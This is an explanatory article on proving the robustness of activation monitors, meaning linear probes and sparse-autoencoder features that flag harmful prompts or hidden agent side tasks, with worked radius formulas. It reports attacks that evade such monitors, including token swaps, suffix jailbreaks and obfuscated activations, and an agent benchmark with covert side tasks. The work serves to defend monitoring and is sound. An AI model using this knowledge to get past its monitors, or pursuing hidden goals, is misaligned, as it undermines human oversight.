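# Certified robustness for activation monitors of language models

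## What activation monitors and certificates are

An activation monitor is a detector that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes a text. The monitor outputs a score or raises an alarm, for instance when a user seems to want help with a cyberattack. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. For a monitor, the property is usually that the alarm stays on, and the set might contain every version of a harmful prompt with two words replaced. Such proofs first became common for image classifiers. Activation monitors are harder to certify because the input is text and a very large network stands between the text and the alarm.

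### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, in a table. Tokens are discrete, so changing one means replacing its embedding with another row of the table, which may be far from the original. This complicates certification because much of the mathematics assumes inputs that vary smoothly.

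The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings information from other tokens into each token's vector (in most language models, only from earlier tokens), and a feed-forward step then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, so each token has a running sum, called the residual stream, that continues from the first layer to the last. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation vector, written h. By the middle layers, h can reflect much of the text before the token, so a monitor might be able to detect something as abstract as harmful intent there.

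### From activations to an alarm

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. To build one, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes, you pick a layer, record its activation vectors for a set of labelled inputs and train a linear classifier on them. Training produces a vector w and a number b. The probe's score for an activation vector h is w·h + b, where w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it. The probe therefore works best when the model represents a concept along a single direction. Many concepts seem to be represented this way, though Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, point to growing evidence that some are not.

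The developer also must choose the score threshold t at which the monitor raises an alarm. The choice depends on which errors the developer considers worse. For a probe that detects requests for cyberattacks, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

A prompt has many tokens and therefore many activation vectors, which the monitor must pool into one score. Oldfield and colleagues apply the probe to the average of the vectors over the whole prompt. This works tolerably on short prompts but can fail badly on long ones, where a few harmful sentences barely change the average. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe with averaging missed about 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks placed in prompts full of computer code. Their better probes take a maximum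 over tokens or over short windows of text. The pooling rule is part of the monitor, so a proof about the alarm must cover it too.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a different readout, the step in which a monitor turns an activation vector into a score. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector h as a few active features from a large dictionary. In the common design, each feature has its own direction and cut-off. The SAE computes how strongly h points in each direction and sets any result below that feature's cut-off to zero, so most features are off for any given input. It then adds up the active features to approximate h. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature that activates on requests for malware can serve as an alarm by itself or as one input to a classifier that reads several features.

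A linear probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour for training, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary from unlabelled activations and needs labels only afterwards. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats linear probing as the baseline and SAEs as one way to improve on it by using more computation in training.

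### Why developers use them

The main reason to monitor activations is that it takes little extra computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, so the monitor adds only the readout. For a linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers, that means 4,096 multiplications and a sum. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model read every exchange could double the computing cost if that model is as capable as the one it monitors. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first set of classifiers against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) raised computing costs by 23.7%, while a later system, which screens all traffic with a linear probe, adds about 1%.

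Several developers now use probes in production. Google runs them on user-facing versions of Gemini, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes its monitoring for cyber misuse. A probe screens all traffic and flags anything that appears related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

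This design relies heavily on the probe to catch harmful conversations, because the classifier checks only conversations that the probe flags. A false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so a developer can set a low threshold. A lower threshold also helps with certification, because a typical harmful prompt scores further above it, which leaves a larger margin for a proof.

Probes can now compete as detectors with monitors that need much more compute. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and coding tasks in which an AI agent sometimes pursues a hidden side task. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. (AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad step above a random innocent one, so guessing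 gives 50%.) Despite this small gap in AUROC, the best probe on one large model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor did when both had a false alarm rate of 1%.

Some of these monitors were more complex than plain linear probes. One of the strongest designs is a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers at once. Simpler probes came close to it on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, an ensemble of linear probes scored 89% and the more elaborate designs scored 98%. This creates a tradeoff for certification, because linear readouts are by far the easiest to prove anything about but can score lower.

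Anthropic also argues that internal representations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. That may well be true of many attacks, but it is not guaranteed. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports monitors whose recall fell from 100% on ordinary tests to 0% under deliberate attack.

### An example monitor

A hypothetical example helps explain the terms used for certificates. A monitor checks a 32-layer model for harmful requests, and a user sends the model a harmful 20-token prompt.

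| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the harmful prompt | 20 tokens |
| Layer that the probe reads | 20 of 32 |
| Size of the activation vector h | 4,096 numbers |
| Length of the probe's direction, ‖w‖ | 1 |
| Score of the prompt, w·h + b | 6 |
| Score threshold, t | 2 |
| Margin, the distance from score to threshold | 4 |

The alarm is on, by a margin of 4 points. These numbers are the same whether h comes from the last token or is an average over all 20. Setting ‖w‖ to 1 doesn't exclude any linear probe, because dividing w, b and t by the length of w leaves every alarm unchanged. Layers 21 to 32 don't affect the alarm, so a proof doesn't need to cover them.

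### What a certificate proves

Suppose the person who sent the prompt can replace some of its tokens. A test shows only whether the alarm still goes off for the replacements tried, and trying them all becomes impossible as the number of replaced tokens grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to replace one of the 20 tokens, about 475 billion ways to replace two, and more than 10¹⁷ ways to replace three. A certificate guarantees that the alarm still goes off for every allowed replacement, without running the model on each.

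A certificate's perturbation set is the collection of changes it covers. The set usually has an adjustable size, such as the number of replaced tokens or, for a proof about activations, the distance that h may move. The certified radius is the largest size for which the proof succeeds. A certificate with a radius of two tokens guarantees that the alarm stays on for this prompt under every replacement of up to two tokens. It does not cover replacements of three tokens, and a different prompt needs its own certificate. Some methods estimate a quantity by random sampling, so their certificates hold except with a known probability of sampling error, perhaps one in a thousand.

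Suppose the alarm still sounds after every replacement of up to three tokens, but some replacement of four silences it. The true radius is three, but nobody knows that yet. An attacker finds a six-token replacement that raises no alarm, which gives an upper bound of five on the radius. Separately, a proof that the alarm sounds after every replacement of up to two tokens gives a lower bound of two. Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound and better proofs can raise the lower bound, and if the two bounds meet, the radius is known exactly.

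A failed attack changes neither bound. Anthropic reports that more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break its newer system, about 198,000 attempts in all, found one high-risk vulnerability. This is good evidence of what skilled people can find in that time, but it gives no lower bound, because the attempts covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs and someone with a new method may try others.

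A lower bound on robustness is sound if it never exceeds the true value, and tight if it is close to the true value. In the example, a certified radius of zero, one, two or three tokens would be sound, and a radius of four would be false. Three is as tight as possible, while zero is sound but useless. A certificate must be sound, because an unsound one is a wrong proof. Tightness is a matter of degree, and tighter bounds usually take more computation. A small certified radius can therefore mean either that the monitor is fragile or that the method is too loose to show how robust it is. Only a successful attack can show that the monitor is fragile.

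### The two links of a full proof

In the example monitor, the prompt affects the alarm only through h, so a full proof can have two parts. The first shows that, for every prompt in the perturbation set, h at layer 20 stays within some region around its original value. The second shows that every h in that region scores at least 2. If the first part can only confine h to a region larger than the one the second part covers, there is no certificate for the alarm, even if both parts are correct.

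Nearly all the difficulty comes from the steps between the text and the activation. A linear probe is a single dot product, and a proof about it takes a few lines. But a small change to the prompt causes a jump from one embedding to another, which then passes through 20 layers of attention and feed-forward steps before reaching h, and any of these may magnify it. Researchers have three main ways of dealing with this. Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network's internals by averaging the alarm over many randomly altered copies of the prompt. Bound propagation computes limits on the activations layer by layer, and Lipschitz constraints cap the factor by which the network can magnify a change.

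As of December 2026, there is no known published end-to-end proof that a probe or SAE monitor on a large language model will still raise its alarm after the input text is changed. The literature is scattered across several fields, so one may exist. So far, researchers have certified individual steps between the text and the alarm, and related systems such as text classifiers, which are trained to sort whole documents and don't read another model's activations.

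## Stating the property to be proved

The first step in certification is to choose the property P that must stay true and the perturbation set B(x) of changed prompts x′. If P is too strong or B(x) is too large, the claim is false and can't be proved. The proof may be easy if P is too weak and B(x) is too small, but it may then cover nothing an attacker would do.

### What must stay the same

For an alarm, the most direct property is that the score of a harmful prompt never drops below the threshold. Writing s(x) for the monitor's score on prompt x, this is

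s(x′) ≥ t for every x′ in B(x).

In the example monitor, the score may drop from 6 to no lower than 2 but may rise by any amount, so the property is one-sided. Work on text classifiers often proves a two-sided property. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) requires f(x′) = f(x), where f(x) is the classifier's label for x, so a text that starts out harmless must also keep its label.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, argue that a safety filter needs only the one-sided version. Their certificate covers only harmful prompts, because a user has little reason to make a harmless request look harmful. This argument is convincing when people type their own prompts, but weaker for an AI agent that reads web pages and emails. A third party could plant text there that sets off the alarm, either to interrupt the agent's work or to overwhelm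 human reviewers with false alarms.

A monitor can satisfy the one-sided property for every perturbation set by always raising an alarm. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) shows the resulting tradeoff for classifiers with one "sensitive" class. As the developer shifts the threshold in favour of that class, its certified radii grow without limit and accuracy on the other class falls to zero. A certified radius is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

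A developer can also certify the false alarm rate, but with a different kind of proof. In the procedure in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), the developer collects the monitor's scores on a sample of harmless cases and sets the threshold at the r-th highest score. A larger r means a lower threshold and more false alarms. The developer picks the largest r for which a statistical upper bound on the false alarm rate stays within a chosen limit. The bound holds with a chosen probability, provided that the harmless cases in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample. It applies to ordinary traffic on average and doesn't cover prompts that someone has altered on purpose. A developer who wants to rule out both missed attacks and constant false alarms needs both kinds of proof.

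For a monitor that uses a single SAE feature as its alarm, the property is that the feature stays on. If zᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on prompt x, this is

zᵢ(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B(x).

When each feature has its own cut-off, this property is the same as the probe property, with the feature's direction in place of w and its cut-off in place of t. Another common design, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k features with the highest scores, so a feature can switch off because other scores rise above its own, even if its own score hasn't changed.

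A developer might also want the whole set of top features to stay the same, for instance to show a human reviewer which concepts were active. If Iₖ(x) is the set of the k most active features on prompt x, the strict version is Iₖ(x′) = Iₖ(x). A milder version requires only that the overlap, the share of the original k features that remain in the set, stays above some level:

|Iₖ(x) ∩ Iₖ(x′)| / k ≥ ρ for every x′ in B(x).

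The strict version is very demanding. With k = 100 and a dictionary of 131,000 features, none of the other 130,900 features may overtake any of the original 100.

### Which of these properties can be true

An attack can show that a property is false before anyone spends time trying to prove it. Li, Srinivas and colleagues ran such attacks on SAEs for Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), using texts of about 5 to 30 tokens. Each attack could change only one token. The researchers tried every position in turn, as well as adding one token at the end, and averaged the results.

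The property about the whole set of top features held least often. On harmful prompts, with an SAE of 131,000 features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, changing a single token reduced the overlap with the original top features to roughly 20–30%. Other models and datasets showed similar trends. Even when a language model replaced one word with a synonym, without trying to disturb the SAE, the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. A certificate that the set of top features is stable would therefore be false for most prompts, even at a radius of one token.

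The results for single features were more mixed. Li and colleagues selected five features per prompt, mostly strongly active ones, and could switch off about 90% of them by changing one token. That figure is an average over positions, and a certificate has to hold at the worst position, so at least that share of the features has a true radius of zero. But the 50 synonym swaps for each prompt switched off none of the selected features. Whether a feature stays on therefore depends on the perturbation set. The claim that it does is usually false if the attacker may use any token. It could be true if the attacker may only use synonyms, although testing 50 swaps doesn't prove it.

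Rewording a whole text disrupts feature activations more than swapping one word does. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) measured how often features of TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small older model, stay active when someone paraphrases the text. Features active at least half the time stayed active in 99.8% of cases with a small SAE and 95.6% with a larger one. For features active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, the rates were only 65.0% and 58.5%. This is a problem for misuse monitors, because a feature for malware requests would be rare in ordinary traffic, perhaps rarer than any feature in those averages.

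The same experiments suggest which features are worth trying to certify. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the active features closest to the top-k cut-off dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. The developer can measure this distance on the original prompt alone. Raising k from 32 to 128 made the SAE's reconstruction of h more accurate but reduced the stability of rare features by 14.8 percentage points. A training method that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors recovered 8.83 points.

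Li and colleagues found that linear probes were much more robust. They trained probes on the model's activations to detect a general property of each text, such as whether a prompt was harmful, and tested them on the prompts they had altered to disturb the SAE. Recall fell by at most 4.5 percentage points for any model and dataset, and by 0 to 2.3 points on harmful prompts. So the activations still indicated that a prompt was harmful even when most of the top features had changed.

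However, Li and colleagues chose those changes to disturb the SAE, not the probe. An attacker targeting the probe would look for different tokens, and Bailey and colleagues' deliberate attacks reduced some monitors' recall to 0%. The tests largely refute the property about top features but leave the one-sided property for probes open, so a probe's score is the most promising thing to certify. A developer who prefers an SAE could train a classifier on many features and require only that the classifier's score stay above t, even if individual features turn off.

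In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted SAEs into language models, so that later layers worked from the SAE's approximation of h. The median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for one jailbreak method and from 19.35% to 9.7% for another. They measured whether the model writes harmful text. It could do so less often even if every SAE feature changed, so these results are no evidence that an alarm based on those features stays on.

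### Which changes the proof covers

Researchers have used at least six kinds of perturbation set. The table gives the size of each for the 20-token prompt, assuming a 50,000-token vocabulary and, for simplicity, one word per token.

| Perturbation set | Members for the 20-token prompt | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two token substitutions | 475 billion | Added or deleted tokens |
| Suffix of 20 tokens | About 10⁹⁴ | Any change to the prompt itself |
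| Synonym lists with eight synonyms per word | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | Words not on the lists, added or deleted words |
| Up to two edits | 2 trillion | Longer changes, including most paraphrases |
| Ball around the embeddings | Infinitely many vectors, often only one real prompt | Most real changes of wording |
| Region of activation space | Infinitely many vectors, an unknown number of prompts | Nobody can list it |

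**Token substitutions.** The ℓ0 distance, written ‖x′ − x‖₀, is the number of positions at which two prompts of equal length differ. The perturbation set contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ d. For a prompt of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it has

Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ C(n, i) · (V − 1)ⁱ

members, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. This set is easy to define and makes no assumption about what the attacker would choose. But it covers only prompts of the original length, so, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, point out, inserting a single word is enough to get outside it. Tokenization causes a similar problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, note that one extra space can make the tokenizer cut a text quite differently, so a change that looks tiny to the person typing it may count as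 many substitutions.

In an **appended-suffix** attack, x′ = x + α, where α is any string of up to d tokens added after the original prompt. Many automated jailbreaks have this form, often with 20 tokens of apparent gibberish. The set of possible x′ is astronomically large, but it can be easier to handle than a few substitutions because the original prompt stays intact. Kumar and colleagues use this fact in their erase-and-check method, which runs a safety filter on the full text, then on the text with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. It raises an alarm if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. If the attacker has added at most 20 tokens, one of the versions is the original prompt, so any harmful prompt that the filter catches on its own will also raise an alarm with such a suffix attached.

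With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this method certified 92% of harmful prompts and passed 97% of safe ones. Kumar and colleagues certified a text filter, not an activation monitor, but the argument works for any detector that can run on shortened prompts. The computation a proof needs can depend more on the structure of the perturbation set than on its size, and this method becomes impractical when the attacker may scatter the added tokens through the prompt. For 20 scattered tokens in the example, the system would have to check every way of erasing up to 20 tokens from a 40-token text, about 619 billion versions instead of 21.

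**Synonym lists.** Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word xᵢ a list S(x, i) of allowed replacements, which includes the word itself. The perturbation set is

B(x) = {x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i}.

An attacker may change every word at once, but may replace each word only with one on that word's list. With up to eight synonyms per word, the example prompt has 9²⁰ variants, and the film reviews in Jia and colleagues' experiments had a median of 10³¹. If the attacker may replace only two words, the example has 12,321 variants, including the original. A developer could run the monitor on all of them, which would be a complete proof.

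The weakness of this set is that someone has to decide which words to list as synonyms, and whether two words mean the same depends on context. Wang and colleagues give the example of a review that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Changing this to "polite" can flip a language model's judgment of the review from positive to negative, and it is debatable whether the model is wrong, since a polite response may not have helped anyone. Real attackers also have no reason to use only the listed substitutions.

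**Edit distance.** The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, and the perturbation set contains every text within distance r. Unlike the substitution set, it covers attacks that insert a word. It is also larger than the substitution set with the same radius. Two edits allow about 2 trillion versions of the example prompt, more than four times as many as two substitutions, so certified radii for the two distances aren't directly comparable. Huang, Marchant and colleagues therefore also compare certificates by "certified cardinality", the number of texts each one covers. This is fairer than comparing radii, though most of the texts counted are nonsense.

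**Balls around embeddings.** Much of the mathematics of certification comes from work on images, where the standard perturbation set is a ball. For text, the equivalent is to let each token's embedding eᵢ move by up to a distance ε:

‖e′ᵢ − eᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every position i.

This set is convenient because it is continuous, but hardly any of its infinitely many points are text, because the model's table has only 50,000 embeddings. If ε is smaller than the distance from each token to its nearest neighbour, the ball contains only one real prompt, the original. If ε is just large enough to include one neighbour for each token, the ball contains 2²⁰ prompts, or about a million.

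**Regions of activation space.** A developer can state the property for activation vectors instead of for text. It can cover every vector in a region around h, or in a region built from the activations of known harmful prompts, as *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) does. The proof then covers any prompt whose activation falls in the region, however it is worded, but nobody can list those prompts. Kezins and colleagues found points in their regions where a classifier failed, but they couldn't turn those points back into text, so they couldn't tell whether any user's prompt could produce them.

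### Why a small ball can change the meaning

For images, a ball is a sensible choice. Every point in it is an image, and if each pixel changes by only a tiny amount, a person sees the same picture. The correct label is then the same everywhere in the ball, so a classifier whose output varies within the ball must be wrong somewhere in it.

Neither point holds for text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between regions of embedding space and the sentences they are meant to represent the "embedding gap". Small balls contain few or no other sentences. Larger balls contain more but are harder to verify, and they may include sentences with a different meaning. In one example, a user asks whether they are chatting with a human, and a language model rewords this as a question about whether someone enjoys conversation. If the embedding of the reworded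 question lies in the same region as the original, a proof that the classifier gives the whole region the same label also proves that it makes an error.

*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that standard embeddings place opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together. Embedding methods learn from the contexts in which words appear, and the two words have the same context in "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". A ball around "hot" that is big enough to include "warm" may therefore include "cold" too. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) partly remedies this by adjusting the embeddings to pull known synonyms together and push known opposites apart. Jia and colleagues use embeddings of this kind to draw up their synonym lists. Casadio and colleagues instead draw a box around a sentence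 and several rewordings of it. They found such boxes easier to verify than balls and better at capturing unseen sentences of the same class.

There is also less reason to focus on small changes to text than to images. An attacker who alters an image usually wants people not to notice. Someone trying to get a harmful request past a monitor doesn't need to hide anything from a human reader, as Kumar and colleagues point out, and can add a suffix longer than the request itself. Attackers therefore have little reason to stay inside a small perturbation set, and the argument for using one is mostly that the meaning stays the same within it and that a proof is feasible.

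### The Human Bound

If enough changes can make a harmful prompt harmless, a good detector's robustness must have a limit. Chen and colleagues derive such a limit for token substitutions. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose information someone must remove to eliminate the harmful meaning. In "explain how to build a bomb", removing only "build" or only "bomb" leaves a suspicious request. Replacing both to get "explain how to bake a cake" leaves nothing harmful, so K = 2.

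Now suppose that a detector always agrees with a careful human and that its alarm survives every replacement of up to K tokens. One of those replacements removes exactly the K key tokens. The alarm must stay on, because the detector is stable, and it must go off, because the prompt is now harmless. Both can't be true, so for the largest radius R,

R ≤ K − 1.

Chen and colleagues call this the Human Bound. They estimated K by hand for 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using their own judgment of which tokens matter. The average of K − 1 was 2.12. The bound can be too high, because a well-chosen replacement may change a request's meaning more than removing a word does. Changing "build" to "defuse" makes the bomb question harmless with a single substitution, so a correct detector would have a radius of zero for that prompt, although the bound is one.

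The typical radius of about two tokens is small partly because the requests are short. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times in the same prompt, the average bound rose to 14.60, because an attacker would have to remove the key tokens from every copy. A long prompt that repeatedly refers to its harmful purpose can therefore have a much larger certified radius than a one-line request.

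The bound also depends on the perturbation set. A synonym preserves the information in the word it replaces, so it doesn't count as removing a key token. If the synonym lists are good, an attacker can replace all 20 words without making the prompt harmless, so a correct detector can be stable under all of those changes. This is less clear for suffixes. They leave the key tokens in place, but Chen and colleagues note that even a short one can change what the request means, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger.

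A monitor can exceed the Human Bound if it makes mistakes. One that raises an alarm for every mention of bombs will keep its alarm on when "build" becomes "defuse". Its one-sided certificate is valid, but some of the prompts it covers are false alarms. This matters if the user gets a refusal. If a second model takes a closer look, as in Anthropic's system, the false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for a larger radius. For a detector without such mistakes, better proof methods can't add much on short prompts, because Chen and colleagues' best average certified radius for a smoothed text detector is 2.02, which is close to 2.12.

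### Monitors that read the model's reply

The monitor discussed so far reads the user's prompt before the model answers. Developers also monitor replies, and Kramár and colleagues describe separate checks on requests and responses as standard for frontier models. A reply monitor has more evidence, since it can react to the harmful text itself and not just to a request for it, but specifying what a certificate should prove is much harder for this kind of monitor.

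Write G(x) for the model's reply to prompt x, and s(x, y) for the monitor's score when it reads reply y to prompt x. Copying the earlier property would give s(x′, G(x′)) ≥ t for every x′ in B(x). This is the wrong requirement, because a changed prompt may lead the model to refuse, and then there should be no alarm. A better version is

if G(x′) is harmful, then s(x′, G(x′)) ≥ t, for every x′ in B(x).

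To prove this property, someone has to define "harmful" for every reply the model might write. For a prompt monitor, a person only has to judge the original prompt and choose a perturbation set that mostly preserves its meaning.

The replies also don't stay close to the original. The model generates one token at a time and feeds each token back in as input, so if a changed prompt alters the first token, the two replies may soon have nothing in common. A 200-token reply has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible versions, and allowing two or three substitutions in the original reply covers only a tiny fraction of them. Most systems also choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

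One way to avoid this is to treat the finished conversation as a single long input. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that a model's activations are a fixed function of all the text it has processed. The developer can therefore prove that the alarm still goes off after a few changes to the text of a harmful conversation, just as for a prompt. But an attacker changes the prompt and lets the model write a new reply, and the resulting conversation may be far outside the set the proof covers.

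Chen and colleagues consider certifying the reply directly, by generating replies to many randomly altered prompts, having a judge mark each reply as safe or unsafe, and proving a lower limit on the share of safe replies. They expect practical certificates of this kind to remain difficult, and instead certify detectors that read the prompt. They also describe the narrower property that the model doesn't begin its reply with "sure". Many automated jailbreaks try to make the model begin that way, and a proof of this property would protect against only those attacks.

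A statistical guarantee is more feasible. *Lumos* (2025) certifies language models on randomly sampled conversations. In one case, each conversation has three turns, with questions drawn from a set of seven about buying illegal drugs, and the model passes only if all three replies are safe. Such a certificate can cover whole conversations and needs no analysis of how a changed token affects the reply. But it concerns how often the model fails on conversations drawn from a chosen distribution, so a model can get a very good result even if a rare conversation always produces harmful text, and an attacker would look for that conversation.

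## Certifying the probe or feature detector on its own

A linear probe has an exact certified radius that takes one line of arithmetic, and single SAE features have almost the same formula.

### Linear probes

Suppose the activation vector moves from h to h + δ. The score then changes by w·δ, which is never lower than −‖w‖‖δ‖ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The new score is therefore at least w·h + b − ‖w‖‖δ‖, and the alarm stays on whenever

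‖δ‖ ≤ (w·h + b − t) / ‖w‖.

The right-hand side is the certified radius, which is (6 − 2)/1 = 4 for the example monitor. This is also the true radius, because moving h by slightly more than 4 in the direction opposite w brings the score below 2.

The certified radius is set by the worst direction, and moving the same distance in most other directions changes the score far less. With 4,096 dimensions, a displacement of length 4 in a random direction typically changes the score by about 4/√4096, or 0.06. A probe can therefore withstand random noise many times larger than its certified radius, so passing a test with random noise is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker.

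The formula also works with common additions to a probe. If the monitor first divides each entry hᵢ by a standard deviation σᵢ, the developer uses wᵢ/σᵢ in place of wᵢ. If the monitor takes the highest score over all tokens, the radius of the highest-scoring token applies, since that token is enough to keep the alarm on. If the monitor averages 20 token vectors, one vector has to move by 80 to shift the average by 4, although changing a token usually moves the vectors of later tokens too.

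Some methods for analyzing the earlier layers produce a box, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each entry of h. Each entry contributes to the score separately, so the lowest score in the box comes from taking the worse limit for every entry:

lowest score = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The alarm stays on throughout the box exactly when the lowest score in the box is at least t. If every entry in the example can change by up to ε, the lowest score is 6 − ε·Σ|wᵢ|. When w has only one nonzero entry, Σ|wᵢ| is 1 and ε can be at most 4. When w is spread evenly over all 4,096 entries, the sum is 64 and ε can be at most 0.0625. Probes that use many entries can therefore be certified only over very narrow boxes.

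### Features of sparse autoencoders

For an SAE feature i with its own cut-off, the score is aᵢ = vᵢ·h + cᵢ, where vᵢ is the feature's direction and cᵢ is a constant. In a ReLU SAE, the feature is on when aᵢ is above zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, aᵢ has to exceed a positive cut-off θᵢ. With θᵢ = 0 for the ReLU case, the feature stays on for every displacement shorter than

(aᵢ − θᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖.

A feature with a score of 3, a cut-off of 1 and a direction of length 1 has a radius of 2. The same formula with the sign reversed gives the distance h can move before an inactive feature switches on.

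In a TopK SAE the features compete, so the radius depends on the gaps between them. Take a feature i in the top set and a feature j outside it. The difference aᵢ − aⱼ is a linear function of h with direction vᵢ − vⱼ, so j can't overtake i until h has moved by (aᵢ − aⱼ)/‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖. The set changes when the first such overtaking happens, and its radius is the smallest value over all pairs:

r = min (aᵢ − aⱼ) / ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖, over every i in the set and every j outside it.

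With k = 100 and 131,000 features, a computer can quickly check all of the roughly 13 million pairs. The radius is likely to be tiny, because in such a large dictionary the 100th and 101st features may have almost equal scores. If they score 1.00 and 0.98, and their directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the radius is at most 0.02/√2, or about 0.014.

A developer who needs only one feature to stay on can certify a larger radius. A feature ranked 60th in an active set of 100 drops out only if at least 41 lower-ranked features overtake it. Each of these has an overtaking distance, the shortest distance h must move for it to overtake the 60th. The 60th feature stays in the set as long as h moves less than the 41st smallest of these distances. This bound is sound but may not be tight, because there may be no single displacement of that length that lets all 41 features overtake it.

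These single-feature radii also certify a minimum overlap between the old and new sets. Suppose a developer computes all 100 radii and the 21st smallest is 0.5. A displacement shorter than 0.5 can then remove at most 20 features, so the overlap stays at 80% or more.

All of these certificates concern movements of h. When Li and colleagues switched off features by changing one token, each successful attack must have moved h at least as far as that feature's radius. The formulas are correct for those features, but the radii are too small to cover every single-token change.

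### Certifying a whole region of harmful activations

A radius around h covers changes to one prompt. Kezins and colleagues instead tried to certify regions that represent harmful text in general. They trained three toxicity classifiers, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, a linear readout scores the last hidden state, and a sigmoid converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. These are fine-tuned text classifiers rather than probes on a separate model, but the readout has the same form as a linear probe. The sigmoid rises with the score, so it doesn't change which point in a region is worst.

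To build the regions, they recorded the activations of 10,000 harmful examples from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. They rotated the axes to match the main directions in which the activations vary, then drew a box around the activations. The rotation makes the box fit more closely. Applying the same rotation to w leaves every score unchanged, so the formula for the worst corner is still exact. They also divided the activations into clusters and drew a box around each cluster.

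No configuration passed. For all three classifiers, the single box contained points that the classifier would label harmless, and the clustered boxes failed too. Every configuration still failed with a threshold low enough to catch every harmful example in a separate test set.

Kezins and colleagues call these points "safety holes" and report that some of the examples used to build the regions already scored below the threshold. Those examples alone guarantee that the single boxes fail, because a box around all 10,000 examples includes every example that the classifier misses. Running the classifier on the examples would have exposed the same errors, along with the text of each one.

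| Classifier | Score threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful examples | Coverage under the Gaussian mixture | Measured recall on 100 harmful test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% | 100% |

The boxes would probably have failed certification even without the missed examples. Suppose that harmful activations vary equally and independently in 4,096 directions, and that the entries of w have equal magnitude. Among 10,000 examples, the most extreme value in each direction is usually almost four standard deviations from the average, so the box extends about that far. At its worst corner, every entry takes the value that lowers the score most, and the score is about 250 of its own standard deviations below average. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which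 makes this figure smaller, but hardly any prompt would come near such a corner. An ellipsoid has no corners, but under the same assumptions, one large enough to contain typical examples would extend to 64 standard deviations below the average score.

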